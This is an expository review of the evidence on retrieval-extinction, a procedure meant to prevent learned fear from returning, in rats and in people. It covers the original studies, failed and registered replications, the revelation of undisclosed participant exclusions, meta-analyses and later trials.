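*Preventing the return of fear using reconsolidation updating and methylene blue* (Auchter, Shumake and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version of the procedure from Monfils's laboratory, with 19 tones an average of two minutes apart. An ordinary extinction session at that pace lasts about 40 minutes, and most of its tones come more than 10 minutes after the first. In the 2009 experiments, a 10-minute pause was long enough for extinction to have its lasting effect. A rat in ordinary extinction therefore gets a reminder and then hears most of its tones when the memory should be open to change, but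 its fear still returns.

Ponnusamy and colleagues raise the same difficulty about reminders in ordinary extinction. To answer it, a defender of the theory has to add that a reminder destabilises the memory only when nothing follows it for several minutes. Most proposed explanations for this depend on how far the reminder contradicts what the rat expects. Without such an explanation, the only reason to add the condition is that the pause worked in experiments.

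The pause also changes the rats' surroundings. In the version that Auchter and colleagues describe, the rats spent the hour in their home cages with their cage-mates, then went back into the chamber for the other 18 tones. But a visit to the chamber alone does not seem to be enough. *Updating appetitive memory during reconsolidation window* (2013) reports that when rats had learned that a light predicted food, the lasting effect of retrieval-extinction depended on their seeing the light again, not just the place.

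### Successes in other experiments

Several groups reported similar results. Ponnusamy and colleagues cite rodent experiments by Clem and Huganir and by Rao-Ruiz and colleagues, and Schiller and colleagues soon reported success in people. In 2017, Auchter and colleagues listed ten animal papers that they counted as replications, but they also acknowledged several failures and wide variation between individuals.

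Their own experiment was fairly large, with 84 rats, including some from lines bred to extinguish fear especially well or badly. About half heard one tone an hour before the other 18, and the rest heard all 19 in one session. The next day, each rat received two shocks without a tone, and the researchers tested its fear a day later. Rats that had undergone retrieval-extinction showed less reinstatement overall.

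The analysis has a weakness, though. Auchter and colleagues had planned to average each rat's freezing over the three tones of the final test, but they analysed only the first tone after finding that the treatment's effect varied from one to the next. They explain this choice openly and had a statistical reason for it, but the variation means that the treatment did not reduce fear steadily across the test. Half the rats had also received methylene blue, a dye that may strengthen memory, although the researchers allowed for this.

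Ponnusamy and colleagues' result creates a problem for the theory, although it looks like a success. They conditioned 69 rats and three days later gave some of them three reminder tones, a 10-minute break and then 50 more tones. A second group heard the 50 tones first and the three reminder tones 10 minutes afterwards. A third group heard all 53 without the break, a fourth had extinction 10 minutes after conditioning, and a fifth had no extinction. Each group had 12 to 15 rats.

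After 21 days, fear had returned in the rats given ordinary extinction, which froze about as much as rats given no extinction. Fear remained low in the retrieval-extinction group, but also in the rats that received the reminder after extinction, too late for it to make the memory modifiable during the extinction session. Ponnusamy and colleagues suggest that holding two different kinds of session close together makes extinction easier to remember later, which would leave the original fear memory in place.

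*Memory retrieval before or after extinction reduces recovery of fear* (Baker, McNally and Richardson, 2013) had already found that the order of retrieval and extinction made no difference in adolescent rats. The two orders may still work by different mechanisms, as Ponnusamy and colleagues allow. Their evidence was also weaker for the normal order, with retrieval first. The difference between retrieval-extinction and ordinary extinction narrowly missed statistical significance after 21 days (p = 0.07), while the comparison for the reversed order was significant.

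### Failures to reproduce the effect

Chan, Leung and colleagues (2010) published the first serious challenge the following year, in *Effects of recent exposure to a conditioned stimulus on extinction*. In six experiments, rats heard the tone once before extinction. This extra retrieval trial significantly increased the return of fear, through both renewal and reinstatement.

The increase appeared only when the reminder and the extinction training took place in the same context, yet Ponnusamy's and Auchter's groups reported benefits after giving both in the same chamber. An ineffective reminder would explain finding no difference, but not a stronger return of fear. If the finding is right, the reminder had the opposite effect in these rats to the one Monfils and colleagues had seen.

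Gershman and colleagues discuss another failure, in mice that had learned to fear a place. Twenty-nine days after the shock, the mice spent three minutes in the chamber as a reminder, then had an extinction session there an hour later. The next day they were no less afraid than mice given ordinary extinction. This is weaker evidence against the 2009 result because the species, the kind of fear and the age of the memory were all different. Fear also has little chance to return after ordinary extinction when the test is the next day in the same chamber, so retrieval-extinction had less room to do better.

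Defenders of the effect could blame differences like these for the failures. Luyten and Beckers, of the Leuven group that also tested the amnesic drugs, therefore repeated three of the key experiments from 2009 as closely as they could, after registering their plan. They reported the results in *A preregistered, direct replication attempt of the retrieval-extinction effect* (2017). Some rats heard a single tone an hour before extinction, while others went through ordinary extinction. The researchers then tested both groups for spontaneous recovery, reinstatement and renewal.

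Retrieval-extinction gave no advantage on any of the three tests. The rats given ordinary extinction behaved much like those in the original experiments, and their fear returned. If it hadn't, the comparison could not have shown whether the reminder prevents fear from returning.

Luyten and Beckers argue that the effects in the 2009 paper may have been inflated. This can happen without misconduct when experiments are small. Suppose retrieval-extinction really lowers fear by half a standard deviation, and a laboratory compares two groups of eight rats. With so few animals, the difference reaches the usual threshold of significance only if it is about 1.07 standard deviations or more, which will happen by chance in roughly 15% of such experiments. If researchers publish only those, every published effect will be at least twice the true one. Another laboratory that plans its experiment around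 the published figure will then use too few rats and probably find no significant difference.

If the original result was inflated, there could still be a smaller real effect. The replication is strong evidence against a large, dependable effect, but a null result in three experiments cannot show that the effect is zero everywhere. No replication can copy the original perfectly, and the midazolam experiments showed that a result can depend on the laboratory and the person running the study for reasons that nobody has identified. The 2009 findings may depend on such factors too, so the replication does not refute them outright, but in that case they would be much less useful to researchers in other laboratories.

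### Fear three hours after extinction

If extinction overwrites the fear while the memory is open, one might expect the fear to be gone as soon as the session ends. Ponnusamy and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with about eight rats per group. They repeated the five treatments, then tested half the rats 3.25 hours after extinction and the other half after 24 hours. The table combines these results with the 21-day test from their first experiment.

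| Treatment | Fear after 3.25 hours | Fear after 24 hours | Fear after 21 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extinction | High | High | High |
| Ordinary extinction | Low | Low | High |
| Three tones, then extinction | High | Low | Low |
| Extinction, then three tones | Low | Low | Low |
| Extinction 10 minutes after conditioning | Low | Low | Low |

The retrieval-extinction rats had calmed down by the end of their session, like the others. Yet at 3.25 hours they froze about 75% of the time, almost as much as rats with no extinction (78%). The procedure had not immediately erased the fear, or even left a functioning extinction memory.

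Ponnusamy and colleagues interpret the delay as support for reconsolidation, because anisomycin's effect is delayed in the same way. On this view, extinction interferes with restabilisation, and the fear fades when the memory fails to restabilise.

The same result fits poorly with the hypothesis that extinction adds new information to the open memory. Before running the experiment, Ponnusamy and colleagues had noted that if the tone became a poorer predictor of shock, fear should be low at both times. A rat that has just learned that the tone is safe, and has stopped freezing, should not need another day to show it. So the evidence that most resembles reconsolidation favours the hypothesis that the procedure blocks reconsolidation, while the slow relearning in 2009 fits better with updating.

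The delay may not be special to retrieval-extinction either. Archbold, Dobbek and Nader (2013), in *Temporal dynamics of recovery from extinction shortly after extinction acquisition*, gave rats ordinary extinction of 16 tones over half an hour and tested separate groups 1, 4, 8 and 24 hours later. More fear had returned at one and four hours than at eight or 24. A memory of ordinary extinction can therefore be hard to express for a few hours and easier later. In the experiment by Ponnusamy and colleagues, ordinary extinction still kept fear low at 3.25 hours, so the two procedures did differ. But a temporary weakness in the memory of extinction would explain high fear at three hours and low fear the next day without any change to the original association.

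### What the animal studies show together

In a 2016 meta-analysis of studies available by June 2014, Kredlow, Unger and Otto found that retrieval-extinction reduced the return of learned fear in animals by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with ordinary extinction. This effect was small and not statistically significant. The effect was large and significant (0.89 standard deviations) for appetitive memories, in which animals have learned to associate a cue with something they want, such as food or a drug.

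If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.21 for fear memories means that the average animal in the retrieval-extinction group does better than about 58% of the animals given ordinary extinction (50% would mean no effect). For appetitive memories, the figure is about 81%. The procedure therefore had its best results in animals with appetitive memories, which Monfils and colleagues had not studied. It had little average benefit for fear memories, and that estimate predates the failed replication by Luyten and Beckers.

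The appetitive result deserves some weight because the experiments behind it varied. Two of the 2013 experiments with a light and food pellets differed from the 2009 experiments in using 56 pairings instead of three and a different strain of rat, yet fewer responses still returned after retrieval-extinction. But selective publication may have inflated the average, as it seems to have done for midazolam.

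### Do differences in procedure explain the failures?

The procedure could work well under some conditions and do nothing, or harm, under others, and still have an average effect near zero. Kredlow and colleagues found two factors that seemed to matter for fear in animals, the number of animals per cage and the time between extinction and the test. The delay could matter under any theory, because spontaneous recovery takes time. The effect of housing is harder to explain, and housing differed even among the apparent successes. Ponnusamy and colleagues kept their rats alone, while Auchter and colleagues kept theirs in pairs.

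Both factors came from comparing experiments that differed in many other ways. A laboratory that houses rats together may also handle them differently, buy them from another supplier or use a stronger shock, and a meta-analysis of a few dozen studies cannot separate the effects of all these differences. Other researchers have suggested that the pitch of the tone, the age of the memory and the form of the reminder matter. With so many possible factors, researchers can nearly always find one that differs between an experiment that worked and one that did not.

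Researchers have now directly tested some possible explanations for the failures. Some rats turn towards a cue that predicts food and others do not, and the second group shows more learned fear a day after conditioning. Monfils's and Lee's laboratories thought this difference might explain some of the failures. According to *Emotional modulation of synapses, circuits and memory*, an editorial on their experiments, retrieval-extinction prevented spontaneous recovery in both groups, so the difference did not explain the failures.

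Cahill and colleagues (2019), in *The role of prediction error and memory destabilization in extinction of cued-fear*, at first did not find the expected effect in rats given an inactive injection. They then lengthened extinction to 19 tones and used two tones in the final test, in case the rats had been freezing too much for a difference to show. They report that retrieval-extinction then reduced the fear that rats relearned. This suggests that details of the procedure can matter, but the researchers made both changes at once, and the change to the final test affected only how well they could measure the result. Adding a shock to the reminder, so that it no longer contradicted what the rats expected, did not remove the benefit.

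A better explanation might start from a measured difference between experiments, as in the related work on extinction soon after conditioning. Maren and Chang found that this early extinction produced very little lasting loss of fear, whereas Ponnusamy and colleagues found that it worked well. Ponnusamy and colleagues note that before the first extinction tone, rats in the unsuccessful studies were already freezing about 80% of the time, compared with 40% or less in their own study. They suspect that using very different chambers for conditioning and extinction kept their rats calmer. A laboratory could test this by varying only the chambers.

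Nobody has yet isolated a factor of this kind that explains why Luyten and Beckers's replication failed. They had matched the original study on the features that earlier critics blamed for other failures, and still found no effect. They therefore doubt the explanations offered so far, and ask anyone who proposes a new one to vary the proposed factor within a single experiment. Other laboratories' successes with light, food and a different strain strengthen their case, since an effect that survives such large changes should not disappear because of a small one.

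## Did the first demonstration in people hold up?

The first experiments on retrieval-extinction in people appeared in *Nature* in January 2010, the year after the rat study, and two researchers, Monfils and LeDoux, worked on both studies. In *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, Schiller, Monfils and colleagues (2010) reported that a single reminder ten minutes before extinction stopped a learned fear from returning for at least a year. The result attracted much attention because it suggested a way to treat trauma without drugs.

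### The 2010 experiments

In Experiment 1, people watched yellow and blue squares appear on a screen for four seconds each. One colour, the CS+, appeared 16 times, and six of those appearances ended with a mild shock to the wrist. The other colour, the CS-, appeared ten times and never came with a shock. The researchers measured fear by the skin conductance response (SCR), a brief change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating. They subtracted each person's response to the CS- from the response to the CS+, so a score of zero meant the person responded equally to both colours.

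Everyone underwent extinction the next day. Twenty people first saw the CS+ once without a shock, as a reminder, then watched a television programme for ten minutes before extinction began. Another 23 had the same reminder but waited six hours, by which time the reconsolidation window should have closed, and 22 had no reminder. All three groups saw the CS+ 11 times that day, so they differed only in when they saw it.

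On the third day the researchers showed the squares again. They measured spontaneous recovery as the score on the first trial of that day minus the score on the last trial of extinction. Fear had returned significantly in the six-hour group and the group with no reminder, but not in the ten-minute group.

Finding a significant rise in fear in two groups but not in a third does not establish that the groups differ. Schiller and colleagues reported a significant difference between groups, but it came from comparing the first four responses on the third day with the next four. That comparison measures how quickly fear faded during the test, not how much had come back since extinction.

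Between 10 and 14 months later, the researchers located 23 of the 65 participants. They excluded four people who had still been afraid at the end of the third day or who did not respond measurably to shocks. That left eight people from the ten-minute group and 11 from the two groups whose fear had returned, which the researchers combined. Each person received four shocks without warning and then saw the squares again. Fear returned in the combined group but not in the ten-minute group. The evidence for a difference between them was weak, though. The amount of fear that returned differed significantly only on a one-tailed test, which reaches significance more easily because it considers only differences in the predicted direction. On an ordinary two-tailed test, the published t value of 1.75 gives a p-value of about 0.10.

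Experiment 2 compared two fears in the same 18 people. They were shown three squares, two of which came with a shock on 38% of trials. The next day they saw one of those two squares and the safe square once each, waited ten minutes, and then went through extinction with all three. On the third day they received four unexpected shocks. Their fear then returned only for the square they had not been reminded of. If the effect is that specific, a therapist would have to remind a patient of each frightening cue separately.

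Each person served as their own comparison, so differences between people could not explain the result. But the published analysis does not seem to have used this within-person comparison. Its degrees of freedom, which reflect the number of independent observations, are those for 54 people who each saw one square, although 18 people saw all three.

Even if the results are accurate, these experiments measured only sweating. Schiller and colleagues acknowledged that they had no direct evidence that reconsolidation caused the effect, and relied on the rat experiments to support that explanation. They also left open whether the effect depended on the timing of extinction or on the separation of the first trial from the rest.

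### How the exclusions came to light

The Leuven group, which had already failed to reproduce the rat result, set out to repeat Experiment 1. In November 2016 it submitted a plan to the journal *Cortex* as a registered report, a format in which reviewers assess the method before data collection and the journal commits to publishing the outcome. *Cortex* accepted the plan in February 2017. McIntosh and Chambers (2020), two of the journal's editors, describe what happened next in *The three R's of scientific integrity*.

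Researchers in this field often exclude some participants because someone who never learned to fear the square, or never stopped fearing it, cannot show whether extinguished fear comes back. According to the 2010 paper, the team excluded people whose score was below 0.1 microsiemens in the second half of conditioning or above 0.1 in the second half of extinction. The team reported an exclusion rate of 8%.

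Within a month of starting, the Leuven researchers found that about three-quarters of their first 35 participants failed these criteria. In March 2017 they stopped testing and asked for the original data. Schiller told them in April that the correct criteria were in a methods article from 2012, but those criteria would have excluded a similar share.

The data arrived in August. In September, Schiller told the journal that the six exclusions in the paper covered only people who had completed all three days. The team had already excluded about half of everyone enrolled, based on "a judgment call after day 1 or 2 data became available".

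This left the Leuven group with no rule to copy. Schiller and Phelps, the senior author, tried to write criteria that would reproduce their decisions, and eventually offered 11 conditions that matched 93% of those decisions. The editors accepted these in place of the criteria in the registered plan, and testing resumed.

In July 2018 the original team corrected the number of people enrolled in Experiment 1 from 71 to 126 (Schiller, Monfils and colleagues, 2018, *Addendum*). The analysis included 65, so the team had excluded 61. In Experiment 2 it had excluded 52 of 70. The addendum also lists criteria describing the final sample, but the team had decided whom to exclude by inspecting the SCR data during collection and analysis. Three people in the final sample of Experiment 1 did not meet the listed criteria, and nine of those excluded did.

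There is a case for inspecting the data by eye, because skin conductance is noisy and an experienced researcher may recognise a bad recording that a formula would not exclude. To avoid bias, however, the person judging the recording should not know the participant's group or final result. The second day's data can reveal the group, because only some participants have a separate reminder trial. If the team made every decision before the third day, it could not have selected people according to whether their fear returned. But the addendum also mentions decisions during analysis, so it is uncertain whether the team had that safeguard.

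Neither the misreporting nor the number of exclusions shows that anyone intended to produce a false result. McIntosh and Chambers credit the original researchers with integrity for admitting the problems and sharing their data.

### The registered replication

Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, recruited 246 people to obtain 124 they could analyse. They excluded 82 for failing to learn the fear, 15 for failing to extinguish it, and 25 for medical, technical and other reasons. So many people probably failed to learn the fear because the CS+ seldom came with a shock.

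The criteria they had received were lenient in one respect, because people counted as having learned the fear if they met any one of six conditions. One was a large enough difference between responses to the two squares on the last trial alone. Yet a third of the people recruited met none of the six.

The replication had 62 people in each of two groups, compared with 20 and 22 in the original. One group saw the CS+ once, ten minutes before extinction, and the other had extinction without this reminder. The researchers left out the six-hour group because they expected it to behave like the group with no reminder. They chose the sample size to give a 90% chance of detecting an advantage of 0.53 standard deviations, the average effect on spontaneous recovery in the human fear experiments that Kredlow and colleagues had analysed. The effect in the 2010 experiment was larger, at 0.73.

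Both groups learned the fear and lost it during extinction. The table shows the average difference between responses to the CS+ and the CS-, scaled to each person's response to the shock.

| Stage | Retrieval-extinction | Ordinary extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of conditioning | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Last trial of extinction | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| First trial the next day | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| **Spontaneous recovery** | **0.21** | **0.16** |
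| Last trial before unexpected shocks | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| First trial after unexpected shocks | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| **Reinstatement** | **0.22** | **0.21** |

Fear returned in both groups, slightly more so after retrieval-extinction. The difference in spontaneous recovery was small and not significant (d = 0.17, p = 0.35), and there was almost no difference in reinstatement (d = 0.02, p = 0.93). Scoring the skin responses with a method more common in other laboratories gave the same result.

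The 95% confidence interval for the difference in spontaneous recovery runs from about 0.52 standard deviations in favour of ordinary extinction to about 0.18 in favour of retrieval-extinction. The data are therefore compatible with a small benefit from retrieval-extinction, but an advantage of 0.53 or 0.73 fits them badly.

The replication did not repeat the original study's one-year follow-up or its Experiment 2. Chalkia and colleagues tested reinstatement on the third day instead of a year later. They argue that a fear that cannot be reinstated after a year should also resist reinstatement after a day. That argument is sound if the procedure permanently changed the memory, as the original paper claimed.

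Even if the effect occurs only in certain people, the replication should have selected the same kind of person, because it used the same shock schedule and nearly the same exclusion criteria. The sample analysed in the original study was unusual in more than one way. The exclusions selected people who learn quickly from occasional shocks, which would have helped to find an effect limited to them. The cut-off for having learned also depended on how strongly a person reacted to the shock itself, so people with strong reactions could qualify with a smaller difference between their responses to the squares than people with weak reactions.

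### Reanalysing the original data

Chalkia, Van Oudenhove and Beckers (2020) used the shared data to check whether the original result depended on which participants were excluded. Their reanalysis, *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms*, has the same main title as the original paper. They ran seven sets of analyses, three following the methods of the 2010 paper and four using more systematic rules for exclusion. The main comparisons for Experiment 1 were as follows.

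| Who was excluded from Experiment 1 | Did fear return less after retrieval-extinction? |
|---|---|
| Nobody | No, recovery was very similar |
| People who failed the criteria printed in 2010 | No, recovery was very similar |
| People who failed the criteria in the 2018 addendum | No, recovery was very similar |
| The people whom the original team had excluded by judgement | The pattern resembled the published one, but the key test for a difference between groups was not significant |

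The comparison with the addendum's criteria is the most damaging, because those criteria disagree with the original team's decisions about only 12 of the 126 people enrolled. If reclassifying so few people removes the difference, the published effect was fragile even among people chosen in almost the same way. The comparison also weakens the argument that expert judgement removed bad recordings and revealed a real effect, since the addendum's criteria removed most of the same recordings.

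The reanalysts could not vary the exclusions in Experiment 2 because they did not have data for all the excluded participants. When they repeated the analysis on the original 18 participants, they could not confirm the reported difference between the two squares, which is a separate problem from how participants were selected.

Some caution about the reanalysis is also reasonable. Two of its three authors, Chalkia and Beckers, worked in the laboratory that ran the failed replication, and the third, Van Oudenhove, also worked on both papers. The reanalysis was the first of a new type of article at *Cortex*, in which researchers check a published claim against the original data. Chambers (2020), in *Verification Reports*, explains that reviewers of later submissions will assess the plan before seeing the results. For this one, the authors and reviewers knew the results from the start. The journal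 may ask the original authors to review such reports, but it does not routinely offer them a published reply. A one-page correction from the following year, *Corrigendum to "Preventing the return of fear in humans"* (2021), is also worth reading for anyone who uses the detailed figures.

These limits matter less than they would for a new experiment. Most of the original data are public, so other researchers can test different exclusion rules. The registered replication also supports the reanalysis, because it found no benefit in new participants under a plan that reviewers had approved before the results existed.

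### What the failure means for reconsolidation

A failed replication of Experiment 1 does not show that recalled memories never become unstable. The researchers did not observe destabilisation or measure protein synthesis, and they tested extinction instead of a drug. The case for reconsolidation also rests on experiments such as the one in which anisomycin weakened rats' fear only when given after a reminder. Those experiments have their own problems, but they are not affected by how many people were excluded from a skin conductance study.

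The reminder may also have been too predictable to destabilise the memory. The CS+ had appeared without a shock on ten of its 16 conditioning trials, so one more such trial on the second day should have surprised few participants. However, the participants in 2010 saw the same kind of reminder after the same schedule of shocks. If predictability explains the failed replication, it also undermines the claim that reconsolidation explained the original success.

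The replication bears more directly on a common defence of retrieval-extinction. Several earlier studies that found no benefit had changed the method, for example by using loud noises to measure startle or by asking people on every trial whether they expected a shock, and these changes may have interfered with the effect. To show that, researchers need at least one set of conditions in which the effect dependably appears, so that they can add the noises or questions and see whether it disappears. The 2010 procedure was the obvious place to start, but it did not produce the effect in a much larger sample.

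The 2010 study had also carried considerable weight in summaries of the evidence. Kredlow and colleagues could include only three human fear experiments that tested spontaneous recovery, and Schiller's was the only one originally reported to show that retrieval-extinction prevented it. McIntosh and Chambers conclude that the study should no longer count as evidence for the effect in people. They do not extend this conclusion to other laboratories' experiments, which have to be judged on their own data.

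The published record may also lack some failures. While handling the two *Cortex* papers, the editors learned of other attempts based on the 2010 procedure that researchers had abandoned because they had to exclude so many participants. Those experiments may have ended before anyone could compare the groups, so they can't be counted as negative results. But if the researchers had had an accurate account of the original exclusions, they would have known to expect such losses before they began.

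## What do the other human experiments and clinical trials show?

Other experiments on retrieval-extinction in people, besides the 2010 one, have had mixed results. The meta-analysis by Kredlow, Unger and Otto, which found little benefit for learned fear in animals, also averaged the human fear experiments available by mid-2014. The benefit was larger in people, with an average Hedges' g of about 0.40.

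The full formula for g includes a correction for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate:

g = (M₁ − M₂) / SD × (1 − 3 / (4N − 9))

M₁ is the average return of fear after ordinary extinction, M₂ is the average after retrieval-extinction, SD is the standard deviation, which measures how much people within a group differ, and N is the total number of people. Suppose each group has 20 people, the averages are 0.30 and 0.20, and the standard deviation is 0.25. The difference is 0.40 standard deviations, and the correction lowers it to 0.39. At a g of 0.40, the average person in the retrieval-extinction group has less return of fear than about 66% of those who had ordinary extinction.

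Kredlow and colleagues also found larger effects in experiments with smaller samples. Selective publication could explain this, as with the midazolam studies. The average also includes the 2010 experiment, whose published result depended on which participants the researchers excluded. The true effect in people is therefore probably smaller than 0.40.

Researchers comparing two separate groups would need about 100 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting even an effect of 0.40. With 20 in each, the chance is below one in four. Experiments that compare two fears in the same person can use fewer people. Most human experiments have been far too small for a single negative result to show that the procedure has no effect.

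### Early successes and failures

Oyarzún, Lopez-Barroso and colleagues (2012), in *Updating Fearful Memories with Extinction Training during Reconsolidation*, described their experiment as the first successful replication of the 2010 result. They replaced the shocks with two loud sounds, a girl screaming and a pig squealing. Two coloured squares each came with one of the sounds on 6 of 16 trials, and a third square never came with a sound. They used different sounds for the two squares so that a reminder of one fear would not also revive the other.

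The next day, people saw one of the two threatening squares and the safe square. They watched television for ten minutes and then went through extinction with all three squares. On the third day they heard the sounds without warning, and ten minutes later they saw the squares again. Their skin conductance responses were larger to the threatening square they had not seen before extinction than to the one they had seen (p = 0.004).

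This direct comparison within the same people is better evidence than a significant return of fear for one square but not for the other. But the researchers analysed only 17 of the 21 people they recruited. The increase in response to the unreminded square since the end of extinction was not quite significant (p = 0.055). People also saw the reminded square 11 times without its sound and the other square ten times, so the reminded square had slightly more extinction.

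Agren, Engman and colleagues reported another success the same year, in *Disruption of reconsolidation erases a fear memory trace in the human amygdala*. They reminded 22 people of a learned fear and began extinction either ten minutes or six hours later. Fear returned in the six-hour group but not in the ten-minute group, and brain scans showed a corresponding difference in the amygdala. Because both groups had a reminder, the experiment tested reconsolidation theory's more specific prediction that the timing of extinction matters. With about 11 people in each group, though, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

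Merel Kindt and Marieke Soeter, of the Amsterdam laboratory that did the early propranolol work, had less success. Their *Reconsolidation in a human fear conditioning study* (2013) used pictures of spiders to compare retrieval-extinction with ordinary extinction in 40 people. Fear, measured by skin conductance, startle, and how strongly people expected a shock, came back in both groups. Retrieval-extinction had also failed to prevent the return of fear in their earlier experiment, which compared two fears within each person.

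Oyarzún and colleagues suggested several reasons for the Amsterdam failures. People may be slower to give up a fear of spiders than a fear of coloured squares. The memories may have been too strong to destabilise, because shocks had followed the pictures on 75% of trials in one experiment and 100% in the other, compared with 37.5% in the successful studies. The 104-decibel noises used to measure startle were unpleasant enough to cause fear themselves. Asking people on every trial what they expected may have strengthened their conscious knowledge of the link between picture and shock.

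Golkar, Bellander and colleagues tested the first of these explanations in *Are fear memories erasable?* (2012). They ran one experiment with cues that people readily fear and another with neutral cues. In both, people learned to fear two cues and saw one of them again ten minutes before extinction. Fear of that cue returned in both experiments, so threatening pictures cannot be the whole explanation. The failed registered replication weakens the other explanations, because it followed the 2010 procedure.

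### The record since then

In their July 2026 review of 242 articles on spontaneous recovery in people, Anderson and colleagues conclude that only a minority of later studies have replicated the 2010 finding. The table shows the two experiments they cite as successes and seven they cite as failures, including the registered replication and Kindt and Soeter's experiment with spiders.

| People | Cues | Measures of fear | Did the reminder reduce the return of fear? |
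|---|---|---|---|
| 219 | Snakes, spiders and coloured circles | Skin conductance, ratings of arousal | Yes |
| 75 | Coloured squares | Skin conductance | Yes |
| 124 | Coloured squares | Skin conductance | No |
| 80 | Combinations of coloured shapes | Skin conductance | No |
| 78 | Birds and fish | Skin conductance, brain waves | No |
| 55 | Shapes | Startle, expectation of the unpleasant event | No |
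| 40 | Spiders | Skin conductance, startle, expectation of shock | No |
| 39 | Unpleasant animal pictures | Skin conductance, expectation of shock | No |
| 36 | Coloured shapes | Skin conductance, startle | No |

The failures involve more than one type of cue and more than one measure of fear. However, the largest experiment in the table, with 219 people, was a success. Its researchers tested people again after 15 days and three months, while most of the other researchers tested them only after a day. Not every positive result should be dismissed as an accident of a tiny sample, although this experiment divided its participants among several conditions.

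Counting successes and failures is a crude way to judge an effect. If the true effect were 0.40 and every experiment compared two groups of 20, fewer than a quarter would find a significant difference. A record of mostly failed experiments could therefore reflect a real but modest benefit, or no benefit and a few chance successes that researchers were keener to publish. Anderson and colleagues did not calculate an average, which might help to choose between these possibilities, because the 242 articles differed too much in their questions and methods. They also did not register the review in advance, and they included only studies that tested spontaneous recovery. This excludes experiments such as Oyarzún's, which tested only whether unpleasant sounds would reinstate the fear.

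### Fear after 30 minutes, six hours and a day

Most human experiments wait a day before testing whether fear has returned, since reconsolidation should take hours to finish. Ni, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested people sooner in *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*. The team, based mainly at Peking University, used much the same coloured squares, shocks and skin conductance measure as the 2010 experiment. Daniela Schiller, who led that experiment, co-wrote the paper, so the test was not fully independent.

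Study 1 compared 30 people who had a reminder ten minutes before extinction with 27 who did not. Half an hour after extinction, everyone received four unexpected shocks and then saw the squares again. Fear returned after ordinary extinction but not after retrieval-extinction. The difference between the groups only just reached significance (p = 0.048).

The 79 people in Study 2 learned to fear two squares and were reminded of only one. The researchers showed both squares the same number of times in total, so that the reminded square did not get extra extinction. They then divided people into three groups of 26 or 27 and gave each group the unexpected shocks after a different delay.

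| Time since extinction | Fear of the reminded square | Fear of the other square |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Did not return | Did not return |
| 6 hours | Returned | Returned |
| 24 hours | Did not return | Returned |

Reconsolidation theory predicts the result after 24 hours, because only the retrieved memory should have been open to change. The result after 30 minutes does not fit the theory, because it appeared too early to depend on the slow building of new proteins and extended to a fear that nobody had been reminded of.

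Ni and colleagues suggest that a different process, suppression, causes the early effect. In other experiments, people who deliberately push a memory out of mind have more trouble recalling it within the next half hour, even when given a different cue. This forgetting can be temporary, and it tends to be greater in people who say they are good at controlling unwanted thoughts. In the 30-minute group, people who rated themselves higher on this ability also showed less return of fear. The correlation was −0.46 for the reminded square, but with only 27 people the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.10 to −0.71. There was no significant correlation at six or 24 hours.

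Study 3 tested whether the early effect depends on the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain that helps to control thought and attention. The researchers divided 75 people into four groups, two of which had a reminder. Eight minutes later, before extinction, they applied 40 seconds of rapid magnetic pulses either to the right prefrontal region, to disrupt its activity, or to the top of the head, as a comparison. They tested everyone an hour after extinction. Fear returned in every group except the one that had a reminder and received the pulses at the top of the head, so the early effect seemed to require both the reminder and normal prefrontal activity.

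Because the pulses came before extinction, they may have affected what people learned during it. Responses during extinction differed depending on where the researchers applied the pulses, although the groups were similar by the last trial. The experiment therefore supports a role for the prefrontal region in the early effect, but it does not show that the region was suppressing the original fear memory.

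### What the reviewers doubted

In the reviews that *eLife* published with Ni and colleagues' replies, one reviewer pointed out that a lower response half an hour after extinction need not involve any change to a memory. The reviewer also asked why the first trial of ordinary extinction does not work as a reminder, a question that also applies to the rat experiments. Ni and colleagues replied that they had set out to find a short-term effect, not to explain why an isolated reminder works.

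Another objection was that the fear score, which subtracts the response to the safe square, can fall when people have only become more wary of that square. The authors checked and found that the response to the safe square had risen in the three groups of Study 2, and had risen more the sooner they tested people. One reviewer thought that without that difference, the 30-minute and six-hour groups would have looked the same. In that case, the unexpected shocks may have made the 30-minute group react to every square, and its fear of the threatening squares may not have been low.

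This objection weakens the 24-hour result much less, because that result compares two threatening squares in the same people, and subtracting the same safe response from both doesn't change the difference between them. The objection also doesn't easily explain the result of Study 1, where responses to the safe square changed similarly in the two groups.

The exclusions cause a separate problem for comparisons between groups. In Study 1, the researchers dropped eight people on the first day because their skin conductance barely changed, and all eight were in the group without a reminder. If each had been equally likely to be in either group, the chance of all eight being in the same group would be 1 in 128. In Study 2, they dropped people for the same reason: 19 from the 30-minute group, 13 from the 24-hour group and five from the six-hour group.

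The authors said they assigned people to groups by date, to avoid switching procedures within a day, and that unheated rooms may have reduced sweating on some dates. They dropped these people before giving the reminder, so the results could not have influenced who was dropped. But because the groups were tested on different dates, they may have differed in temperature or other factors that affect sweating. The comparison of two squares after 24 hours is again more reliable, because both measurements came from the same person in the same session.

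The editors judged as "solid" the evidence that the prefrontal cortex contributes to the early effect, but thought inconsistent analyses left some of Ni and colleagues' other claims with limited support. The 24-hour result is still one of the better findings in favour of retrieval-extinction in people. The difference between the two squares was large and highly significant (p < 0.001), and the design avoided the main weaknesses of the other comparisons. But the result comes from 26 people, and Golkar and colleagues had found no such difference with a similar design.

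The return of fear at six hours partly resembles the temporary return that Ponnusamy and colleagues saw in rats a few hours after retrieval-extinction. In the rats, fear did not return at that point after ordinary extinction, whereas in people, fear of both squares returned at six hours and only fear of the reminded square was low the next day. Each group in Study 2 took only one test, so nobody has yet observed fear disappear, return and disappear again in the same person.

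### Treating phobias

A laboratory fear is usually a day old when researchers try to change it, while a phobia may have lasted for decades. Schicktanz, Dechent and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of the histone deacetylase inhibitor valproic acid*, summarise earlier attempts to add a reminder to exposure therapy. Some researchers reported that fears of spiders or flying improved for up to six months. Shiban and colleagues (2015) treated spider phobia in virtual reality, with or without a reminder beforehand, and found that the reminder made no difference.

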